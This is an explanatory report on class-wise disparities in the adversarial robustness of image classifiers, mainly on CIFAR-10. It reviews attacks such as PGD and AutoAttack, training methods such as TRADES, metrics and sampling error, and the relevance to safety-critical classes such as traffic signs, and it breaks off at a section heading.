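# Class-wise robustness disparity in adversarially trained neural networks

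## Adversarial training and how robustness is counted class by class

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, but a typical network trained this way recognizes about two thirds of cars under attack and only about one sixth of cats. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* on a network trained on equal numbers of cat and car images, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the gap. Such a difference between the classes of a single model is called class-wise disparity. Its measured size depends on the attack used and on a finite set of test images.

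### Attacks within a fixed radius

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described adversarial examples as ordinary inputs altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses a formal version that limits the size of the change to a perturbation radius, ε. For an image x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class.

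The most common distance measure in this literature is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual radius is 8 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. This radius appears in papers as 8/255, 0.031 or 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them, each by at most 8. The permitted images fill a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the original, and an attack searches that box for an image that the model misclassifies.

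Nobody can try every point, so most attacks follow gradients. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) shows how to adjust the model's weights. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and move the image in the direction that makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one jump of size ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it as follows:

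1. Pick a random point inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, for every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Push any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the weights and y for the true class:

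$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured, somewhat optimistically, that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein traced two weaknesses of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a model is extremely confident. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients.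 An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the standard attack used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

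An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper limit, and the overestimate may differ between classes. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) attacked one adversarially trained model with the one-step method and then with PGD, the stronger attack. Robust accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower under PGD for cars and 16.2 points lower for cats. A weak attack can therefore make the classes look more equally robust than they are.

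### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most for given weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the average loss low even under that attack. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two by running PGD against the current model on each batch of images, then updating the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8 on CIFAR-10. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With natural training, the same kind of network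 reaches 95.2% on unaltered images.

This objective does not refer to classes. The expectation weights every training image equally, so a gain on cars offsets an equal loss on cats. Mądry and colleagues observed an extreme case of this, though they were not studying class balance. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although natural training could have made them accurate. Such a network classifies every image of that class correctly, even under attack, and misclassifies all other images.

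TRADES, the other training method that recurs throughout this literature, separates accuracy from robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the loss

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The TRADES loss has two terms, with a weight on the second that the original paper writes as 1/λ and most later papers write as β. The first term is ordinary training on the unaltered image. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions for the image and its attacked copy, regardless of the true label. The attack that produces this copy starts from a tiny random displacement, because at the image itself the two predictions coincide and the gradient is zero.

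The weight β sets the balance between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small residual network (a common type of image classifier), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The tradeoff worsens at higher β. Between β = 2 and β = 5, the network gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy but lost 3.5 points of standard accuracy.

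Behind the two terms lies an identity:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

It holds because an image can fail under attack in two mutually exclusive ways. Either the model misclassifies the unmodified image, which counts as a failure because every radius includes a change of zero, or it classifies that image correctly but some point within ε of it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes.

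Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between standard and robust error with a toy problem that also shows a class-wise disparity. A line segment is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The ideal ordinary classifier has no standard error, but an allowed perturbation can move any point into the other class, so its robust error is 100%. The lowest achievable robust error is 50%, which a classifier reaches by predicting the same class everywhere. Its robust error is then 0% on one class and 100% on the other.

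Xu and colleagues apply the identity to each class separately. The table gives percentages for their PGD-trained network on the two classes with the highest errors under natural training and the two with the lowest. The boundary column is the difference between the other two columns.

| Class | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
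| Ship | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |

Robust error is 48.4 points higher for cats than for cars. Standard error accounts for 28.7 of those points, so more than half of the gap comes from unequal accuracy on unattacked images. The remaining 19.7 points are boundary error, which is measured as a share of all images in the class. This understates the difference in resistance to attack, because the model classifies fewer cats correctly to begin with and so has fewer correct answers to lose. The attack overturns 73% of the cats that the model gets right, compared with 30% of the cars.

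### Ten accuracies in place of one

Class-wise robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, whose balanced, non-overlapping classes suit the question. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Pickup trucks, which could pass for either cars or trucks, are excluded from both classes.

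Ten robust accuracies are awkward to compare across models, so researchers condense them. The worst-class robust accuracy is simply the lowest of the ten. The largest gap, which Tian and colleagues call maximum class-wise discrepancy, is the highest minus the lowest. The class-wise variance averages the squared distances from the mean, where C is the number of classes, a_c the accuracy of class c and ā the mean over classes:

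$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2$$

For example, one row of their results comes from a wide residual network that they trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031.

| Class | Robust accuracy (%) | Distance from mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8 | +11.6 | 135 |
| Car | 71.6 | +19.4 | 377 |
| Bird | 39.1 | −13.1 | 171 |
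| Cat | 25.3 | −26.9 | 723 |
| Deer | 36.7 | −15.5 | 240 |
| Dog | 38.6 | −13.6 | 185 |
| Frog | 57.4 | +5.2 | 27 |
| Horse | 59.5 | +7.3 | 53 |
| Ship | 63.1 | +10.9 | 119 |
| Truck | 66.8 | +14.6 | 213 |

The mean robust accuracy across the ten classes is 52.2%. Cats are the worst class at 25.3%, and the gap between the best and worst classes is 71.6 − 25.3 = 46.3 points. The squared deviations from the mean add up to about 2,244, so the variance is about 224 and the standard deviation is about 15 points. Cats alone account for almost a third of the variance.

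These measures can rank two models differently on fairness. In the same table from Tian and colleagues, a TRADES model under the same attack has a higher worst-class accuracy, 29.4% on cats. But its accuracy on cars rises even more, to 80.6%, which makes it worse on two other measures by widening the gap to about 51 points and raising the variance to 264. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a normalized standard deviation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. On that measure the two models tie, at about 0.29 each. The TRADES model is better for someone concerned about accuracy on cats, and reporting only the variance would hide this.

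A worse defect of both the gap and the variance is that they improve when strong classes get weaker. If all ten classes dropped to the cat class's 25.3%, the gap and the variance would both fall to zero, but robustness on cats would not improve. A claim of reduced disparity therefore means little without the mean and worst-class robustness.

### Sampling error, floors and ceilings

Robust accuracy measured on a test set is an estimate, because the test set is only a sample. For a class with true robust accuracy p and n test images, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 1.4 percentage points when n is 1,000 and p is near 25%. Statisticians call this the standard error, but this report calls it the sampling error because "standard error" already refers here to the error rate on unaltered images.

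A rough 95% range for cats in the table is 22.6% to 28.0%. Cats clearly rank last, since the next class, deer, is 11 points higher. The order of deer, dogs and birds is uncertain because only 2.4 points separate them. Testing two models on the same images cancels some of the sampling noise when comparing them, but a reported one-point gain on cats still deserves little weight. The formula also omits variation from retraining the same network with different random seeds.

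Sampling error grows quickly when there are fewer images per class. Tian and colleagues ran some of their more computationally demanding attacks on only 200 images per class, which gives a class with 25% accuracy a sampling error of 3.1 points. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, has only 100 test images per class, which raises that error to 4.3 points. The lowest of the 100 measured accuracies will usually belong to a class that has low true accuracy and also scored below it by chance, so the worst-class accuracy comes out too low. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the average of the worst tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100, which pools 1,000 images again. Noise also inflates the variance between classes. It can add at most 2.5 on average on CIFAR-10, where the variance is 224, but as much as 25 on CIFAR-100, where Tian and colleagues measured a variance of 213.

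The other problem comes from the percentage scale itself, and more test images don't fix it. When the mean accuracy is near 0% or 100%, the classes have little room to differ. For a mean of m percent, the variance across classes cannot exceed m(100 − m), which is 2,500 at a mean of 50% but 475 at 5% or 95%. PGD at a radius of 8/255 defeats the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues on every image, so its robust accuracy is 0% in every class and the variance is zero.

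The ceiling on variance complicates comparisons between natural and adversarial training. Tian and colleagues compare the variance of standard accuracy in a naturally trained CIFAR-10 model, 10.75, with the variance of robust accuracy in an adversarially trained one, 284.43, a 26-fold difference. (Their network is smaller than the one in the table above, so the value differs.) But naturally trained models average roughly 93% on unaltered images, where the limit on the variance is about 650, while the limit for a model near 52% is about 2,500. As a share of these limits, the difference is about sevenfold, which is still large and probably the fairer comparison.

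### What "robust fairness" asks for

Xu and colleagues gave the problem the name "robust fairness" and stated two conditions that a fair robust model should meet. Equalized accuracy means that the standard error is about the same whichever class an image belongs to. Equalized robustness means the same for the robust error. Taken alone, the second condition would approve of the naturally trained network that fails on everything, so they ask for the lowest overall robust error among models that satisfy, for every class i,

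$$R_{\text{std}}(i) - R_{\text{std}} \le \tau_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{rob}}(i) - R_{\text{rob}} \le \tau_2$$

Here R_std and R_rob are the standard and robust errors, over all images or within class i, and τ₁ and τ₂ are small tolerances that the designer picks. The constraints limit only how much worse than average a class may be. The paper's PGD-trained network is far from meeting them. Its standard error on cats is 19 points above the average, and its robust error on cats is 26 points above.

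*GF-Score* (2026), which extends the question to certified scores for each class, still uses the name and lists several later training methods under it. The name can mislead readers who know "fairness" from debates about discrimination, which compare groups of people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that equalized accuracy comes from that tradition, but the groups in CIFAR-10 are image classes such as airplanes and frogs. The measurements also differ, because class-wise disparity groups test images by their correct label, whereas a demographic audit groups them by an attribute of the person shown, which may be unrelated to the label.

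Xu and colleagues raise the case of a face identification system that protects some ethnic communities less well than others. Each class in such a system would typically be one individual, and a community would be a large set of classes. Differences in robustness between individuals might average out within communities, or the less robust classes might be concentrated in one community. Finding out which would require measuring robustness by community.

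## Class-by-class tests of trained models

Two groups independently reported the class-wise disparity in October 2020, and a third followed in 2021 with more datasets and more attacks. All three found it in adversarially trained networks, where cats were the weakest class on CIFAR-10. They disagree about whether naturally trained networks have it too.

### A protocol fixed in advance

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote down the protocol for *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* before they ran the main experiments. They had already seen the disparity in one network on CIFAR-10 and wanted to test how general it was. They planned to use several families of convolutional network and six datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also decided in advance that if the same classes were weak in different networks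 trained on the same data, they would conclude that architecture had little to do with the disparity.

They compared networks by cosine similarity, apparently computed on each class's deviation from the network's mean accuracy, since raw accuracies all near 99% would always give a similarity close to 1 and some of the reported values are far lower. A value of 1 means that two networks are above and below their mean accuracy on the same classes and in the same proportions, and a value of 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

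On CIFAR-10, every pair of architectures had a similarity above 0.93. The lowest values were 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet, and the average on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, was about 0.84. The two networks trained on MNIST reached only 0.64, but the accuracy of naturally trained networks varies by less than a point between MNIST classes, so chance strongly affects the order. Changing the optimizer, weight decay or learning-rate schedule on CIFAR-10 left the similarity above 0.97. Class accuracies fluctuated early in training, and their order became stable once the learning rate fell.

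These comparisons all used naturally trained networks and unaltered images. In their protocol, Benz and colleagues planned to report class-wise robustness for an adversarially trained network on every dataset, but they published adversarial training results only for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, they compared five PGD-trained architectures, and every pair scored above 0.92, again for accuracy on unaltered images. The study therefore shows that architecture has little effect on which classes are hard to recognize, but it gives much less evidence about which classes are hard to defend against attack.

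The ranking also depends on the kind of disturbance. When Benz and colleagues replaced attacks with natural corruptions, dogs became the weakest class under most of them, including simulated frost and pixelation. Under random noise, frogs scored much higher than every other class because the network labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs. A class can therefore look robust because the network tends to predict it when it misclassifies images.

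### Ten classes under PGD training

Xu and colleagues report the robustness figures that the first study mostly lacks. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, once naturally and once with PGD at a radius of 8/255, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. They then did the same with a wider, 28-layer network. The table gives their error rates in percent.

| Class | Standard error, natural training | Standard error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training, wider network |
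|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 | 41.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 | 77.2 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 61.6 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 | 60.9 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 | 39.4 |

(The paper's running text puts the two cat errors under PGD training at 32.8% and 82.4%, slightly below its tables. Nothing turns on the difference.)

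In both networks, cats have the highest robust error and cars the lowest, and all four vehicle classes have lower error than birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. The order of the classes in the middle is less consistent between the networks. Robust error on frogs is 9.4 points higher in the wider network, although that network is more robust on average. Sampling error on 1,000 images cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

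Benz and colleagues did not publish the similarity of robust errors across architectures, but it can be computed from these figures. The cosine similarity between the two networks in the table, computed on deviations from the mean, is 0.96. The similarity between the smaller of the two and the wide residual network that Tian and colleagues trained in a different laboratory is 0.99. At least on CIFAR-10, the ranking of classes by error is therefore about as reproducible for adversarially trained networks under PGD as it is for ordinary networks on clean images.

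A class's difficulty on clean images only roughly predicts its weakness under attack. With natural training, deer have a standard error of 6.1%, close to the average. After PGD training, they have the second-highest robust error and the highest boundary error of all ten classes, at 53.9% compared with 47.9% for cats.

Xu and colleagues found similar disparities under attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall length of a change instead of its largest component, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. On SVHN, robust error under PGD training ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a heavy weight on its robustness term lowered the average robust error from 56.4% to 49.3% and the worst class's error from 82.7% to 77.6%, which widened the gap between them by 2 percentage points.

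### Six datasets, four defences and five attacks

To test how far the pattern extends beyond CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues trained one network naturally and one adversarially on each of six datasets. They then compared the first network's standard accuracy with the second's robust accuracy under PGD. STL-10, in the table, is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Largest gap, natural training (points) | Largest gap, adversarial training (points) | Variance, natural training | Variance, adversarial training |
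|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 2.71 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 2.78 | 110.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 10.75 | 284.43 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 151.98 | 250.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 115.62 | 212.82 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 501.70 | 637.21 |

Every dataset shows a robustness gap. It is smallest on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy exceeds 95% and the classes have little room to differ. On the next four datasets it is between 37 and 53 points, and on ImageNet it is nearly 80.

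The rows are not strictly comparable. The attack radius was 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST, 0.031 on the four middle datasets and 0.007 on ImageNet, so the largest gap in the table was measured under the smallest perturbation. Datasets with more classes also tend to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, because they have more candidates for both extremes. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Tian and colleagues plotted only 12 randomly drawn classes. The table's gaps for these two datasets are close to those in the plots, so they may be based on the same 12 classes. If so, the gaps over all classes are probably larger.

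On CIFAR-10 they also tested each of four defences against five attacks. The defences were the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and two later methods, MART and hypersphere embedding (HE). MART gives special treatment to training images that the model misclassifies, and HE changes how the network represents images before it classifies them. The attacks were the one-step method, PGD, an attack with a different loss function, and two black-box attacks, which do not use the defended model's weights.

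Cars were the most robust class and cats the least robust in all 20 combinations. Cats were sometimes last by only a small margin. Under the attack with the different loss, the TRADES model scored 38.5% on cats and 39.0% on birds, a difference well within the sampling error for 200 images per class. Cats still came last far too often for chance to explain, though the 20 results are not independent because they come from four networks and one set of test images.

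Tian and colleagues concluded from this consistency that the dataset plays an important role, and Benz and colleagues concluded much the same from their similarity scores. Both groups observed that networks mostly confuse classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs. But neither comparison varied only the images, which would be necessary to test whether the dataset causes the disparity.

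### Whether natural training already produces the disparity

Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that the disparity between classes "does not exist in naturally trained models" tested on clean samples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* and infer that the perturbations used in adversarial training must cause the disparity. Benz and colleagues, however, report that ordinary networks also show a disparity and that adversarial training enlarges it.

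The evidence does not support the claim about robustness, because the naturally trained network misclassifies every image at a radius of 8/255, which leaves no differences between classes to compare. A smaller radius would show differences. At a radius of zero, where robust error equals standard error by definition, the network's error is already 9.5 percentage points higher on cats than on cars. A parallel study by Nanda and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by measuring how far images lie from the decision boundary, which does not require choosing one radius for all classes.

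The claim does not hold for standard accuracy either. Xu and colleagues describe the natural standard errors as similar, at "around 7±5%", but that range is wide relative to its midpoint. The error is 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars. With 1,000 test images in each class, that difference is almost nine times its sampling error. Later in the paper, they concede "slight disparities" in naturally trained models and ask whether the larger disparity after adversarial training might simply result from lower average accuracy.

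Their measurements provide a partial answer because they include standard error by class under both kinds of training. Comparing these errors is fairer than comparing one network's standard accuracy with another's robust accuracy. The last three rows below are derived from their ten-class table.

| Measure of standard error on CIFAR-10 | Natural training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat minus car (points) | 9.5 | 28.7 |
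| Cat divided by car | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Cat divided by the ten-class mean | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Variance over the ten classes | 7.6 | 84.9 |

Adversarial training tripled the gap in error between cats and cars in percentage points, but slightly reduced the ratio, because it multiplied the car error by 3.4 and the cat error by 3.1. Across all ten classes, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 for ships to 3.6 for birds, with no clear relation to the class's error under natural training. Dogs, for example, were the second-hardest class under natural training, but their error grew by a factor of 2.7, slightly less than the average.

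The networks trained by Benz and colleagues behave in much the same way. Their naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean accuracy of 92.9% and classified 83.7% of cats correctly, so its error on cats was 2.3 times its mean error. After adversarial training, mean accuracy on unaltered images was 78.9% and accuracy on the worst class was about 30 points lower, so the error on that class was about 2.4 times the mean.

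On CIFAR-10, then, adversarial training roughly triples the class errors, which were already unequal, and leaves their ratios about the same. Errors do not always grow proportionally, however. On SVHN, the standard error of the digit 8 rose from 6.1% to 19.8% and that of the digit 1 from 2.7% to 6.2%, so the ratio between the worst and best digits grew from 2.3 to 3.2. The order of the digits also changed. The digit 6 was among the easier ones under natural training but had the third-highest robust error after adversarial training.

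Whether to compare percentage points or ratios depends on the question. Adversarial training makes the model misclassify another 23.5 of every 100 cat images, compared with another 4.3 of every 100 car images, so the percentage-point change matters to someone who needs the model to recognize cats. The claim that adversarial training particularly harms hard classes is about mechanism, and the near-constant ratio on CIFAR-10 fits poorly with it.

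Tian and colleagues measured a 26-fold difference in variance on CIFAR-10 (28 in their text). The factor is about 25 on MNIST and 40 on SVHN, but below two on STL-10 and CIFAR-100 and only 1.3 on ImageNet. The large factors all come from datasets on which an ordinary network is nearly perfect, which limits how much its accuracy can vary between classes. On the other three datasets, the naturally trained networks already had gaps of 30 to 68 points between their best and worst classes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that natural training treats classes alike, and it suggests that much of the contrast on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing a dataset that is easy without an attacker.

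### What weak attacks hide

The one-step attack understates the gap between cats and cars in more than one network, and an even weaker attack understates it further. The table shows robust accuracy on cats for the four defences of Tian and colleagues, with the gap between cats and cars in brackets. The transfer attack computes its changes to the images on a separate, naturally trained network, then uses the changed images against the defended one.

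| Defence | Transfer attack | One-step attack | PGD | Temperature-scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 68.3 (19.4) | 41.5 (39.7) | 25.3 (46.3) | 25.2 (46.8) |
| TRADES | 68.0 (24.2) | 41.9 (44.0) | 29.4 (51.1) | 26.2 (53.8) |
| MART | 66.7 (28.0) | 45.7 (39.2) | 35.4 (42.6) | 26.3 (50.8) |
| HE | 60.8 (35.1) | 42.2 (42.3) | 34.5 (44.8) | 17.6 (54.1) |

The gap widens from left to right in every row. For the PGD-trained network, it is 19 points under the transfer attack and 46 under PGD, so testing with the transfer attack alone would understate it. Tian and colleagues attribute the widening to how far images lie from the decision boundary. Many cat images lie close to it, so a slightly stronger attack pushes them across. Most car images on which a weak attack fails lie farther away, so the stronger attack fails on them too.

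The last column comes from an attack that they designed around this observation. They noticed that the defended networks give flat predictions for animals, with probability spread over several classes, and that deer and cats have the flattest predictions of all. Flat predictions weaken PGD for a reason that the gradient makes visible. Write z_k for the network's raw score for class k and p_k for the probability that it assigns to that class after dividing all scores by a constant T, the temperature. For an image x of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

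$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term pushes the image towards one rival class, weighted by that class's probability. Ordinary PGD uses T = 1. If a cat image has dog, deer and frog as rivals of similar probability, the attack moves in a combination of the three directions and may not reach any of those classes. A smaller T increases the differences between the scores, so nearly all the weight among the rivals falls on the strongest one. Changing T also changes the overall size of the gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

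Tian and colleagues tried temperatures that multiplied the scores by 2, 5, 10 or 50, and reported the most damaging setting for each defence. Choosing the setting on the test images does not bias the result in the attacker's favour, because every adversarial example found does fool the network. The network trained with plain PGD, whose predictions are the least flat, lost only 0.3 points on average. MART lost 3.9 points on average, with losses of 9.1 on cats, 10.2 on deer and 0.9 on cars. HE, which has the flattest predictions, lost 10.3 points on average, 16.9 on cats and 24.9 on deer.

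The modified attack changes how the defences compare as well as the size of the gaps. Under ordinary PGD, MART appears ten points more robust than plain PGD training on cats, the weakest class, and HE appears nine points more robust. These apparent improvements were mostly due to failures of the attack. Under the modified attack, MART's advantage falls to 1.1 points, which is within sampling error, and HE is almost eight points worse than plain PGD training.

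MART shows the same weakness under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues (2024) report average and worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four wide residual networks at a radius of 8/255. The fourth network's training adds AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs.

| Defence | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 55.9 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
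| TRADES | 55.3 | 27.1 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| MART | 56.2 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 22.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | 59.2 | 28.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 |

Of the four networks, MART has the highest worst-class accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack widens the gap between average and worst-class accuracy in three of the networks and leaves it unchanged in the fourth. The changes are modest except for MART's. For networks without unusually flat predictions, 20-step PGD measures the disparity fairly well but slightly underestimates it.

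Stronger attacks widen the gap between classes only until accuracy in the weakest class nears zero. Beyond that point, they can only lower accuracy in the other classes, so the gap begins to close. CIFAR-100 is already near that point. A smaller network that the 2024 group trained with TRADES correctly classified 23.6% of all test images under AutoAttack but only 1% of those in its worst class, or one image out of a hundred.

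### Results for current models

Most of the evidence comes from networks designed before 2021, and newer class-by-class measurements mostly repeat the earlier setting. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy under PGD of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats. This gap of 50.7 points is as large as those reported in 2021, but the network also closely resembles the ones tested then.

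*GF-Score* is the broadest recent survey, covering 17 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four. Cars were the strongest class in ten, horses in five and trucks in two. These results agree with the earlier findings and extend them to models trained with extra or artificially generated images. But the scores come from the models' confidence on unattacked images, and the models seem to date from 2021 or earlier.

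Class-by-class AutoAttack results for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find and may not have been published. RobustBench ranks models by a single robust accuracy figure. Papers on fairness methods do run AutoAttack, but they tend to report only summaries. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tabulate summary measures for each attack. It is therefore an open question whether today's leading defences have narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between cats and cars or only raised both, although a single evaluation run on any released model could answer it.

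Even less is known about vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it against written labels. Several groups have adapted adversarial training to these models, the best known of which is CLIP, but published comparisons usually report accuracy for each dataset rather than for each class. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) includes results for CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned with an existing method called TeCoA. Their robust accuracy was 18.9% on ImageNet, 21.9% on a set of flower species, 38.4% on cat and dog breeds and 55.5% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) averages TeCoA's robustness over its own set of benchmarks and reports 48.2%.

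A spread of 37 points between datasets makes large differences between classes likely, but it does not measure them, because the datasets also differ in how many labels they have and how similar those labels are. The user of a vision-language model also writes the list of labels at test time, whereas a CIFAR-10 network has ten fixed outputs. Adding "lynx" to a list that already contains "cat" gives an attacker a similar class to target, so the robustness of the cat class would depend on both the model and the list.

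## Stop signs, pedestrians and other safety-critical classes

A weak cat class on CIFAR-10 endangers nobody, but the researchers who reported the disparity worried that the same pattern might appear in a system where one class matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues imagined a traffic-sign recognizer that performs well overall but is easy to fool on a few particular signs. Benz and colleagues gave the example of a driving system whose weak class is "human". Both examples are hypothetical, since neither group trained a model for driving.

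### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People approve a model on its average robustness.
2. Some classes are far less robust than the average.
3. An attacker can choose which class to attack.
4. Errors on some classes do far more harm than errors on others.

If all four hold, a model can pass its evaluation and still fail often in exactly the places where failure is most harmful.

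The first premise accurately describes research. Benz and colleagues observed that earlier work mainly reported averages, and leaderboards still do. This does not show whether carmakers and regulators also approve systems on averages. The second premise holds on the standard benchmarks.

The PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues illustrates the third premise. An attacker who picks CIFAR-10 test images at random gets a wrong answer 56.4% of the time, while one who picks only cats gets a wrong answer 82.7% of the time. Part of this difference exists without an attack, because the network also misclassifies unaltered cat images more often than average. But even among images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, choosing only cats raises the success rate from just under half to 73%.

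An attacker who could also choose the individual image would do better still. Even among cars, the most robust class, PGD defeats about a third of the test images, so an attacker could always succeed by picking one of those. The class figures therefore matter most for attackers who want to target a certain kind of object but cannot choose the example, such as the stop sign at a particular junction.

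The fourth premise changes which class such an attacker would choose. Write R_i for the robust error of class i and c_i for the harm that an error on it causes. The expected harm from attacking class i is c_i R_i, so the attacker looks for

$$\max_i \; c_i R_i$$

With the numbers above, cars become a better target than cats once an error on a car does more than 2.4 times as much harm as an error on a cat. A critical class can therefore be the most attractive target even if it is the model's most robust class. This is another reason to test each class, but it also means that the gap in robustness between classes is not what matters most for safety.

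The harm from a misclassification also depends on which class the model predicts instead. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably slow down, whereas one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign may not. Robust accuracy counts both errors equally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) adds a safety score that accounts for the severity of errors. One of its tests used PGD to attack AlexNet, an older image classifier, on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. Accuracy fell by 47.4% and the safety score by 47.0%, which suggests that few of the new errors were harmless.

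### A minimum level for the critical class

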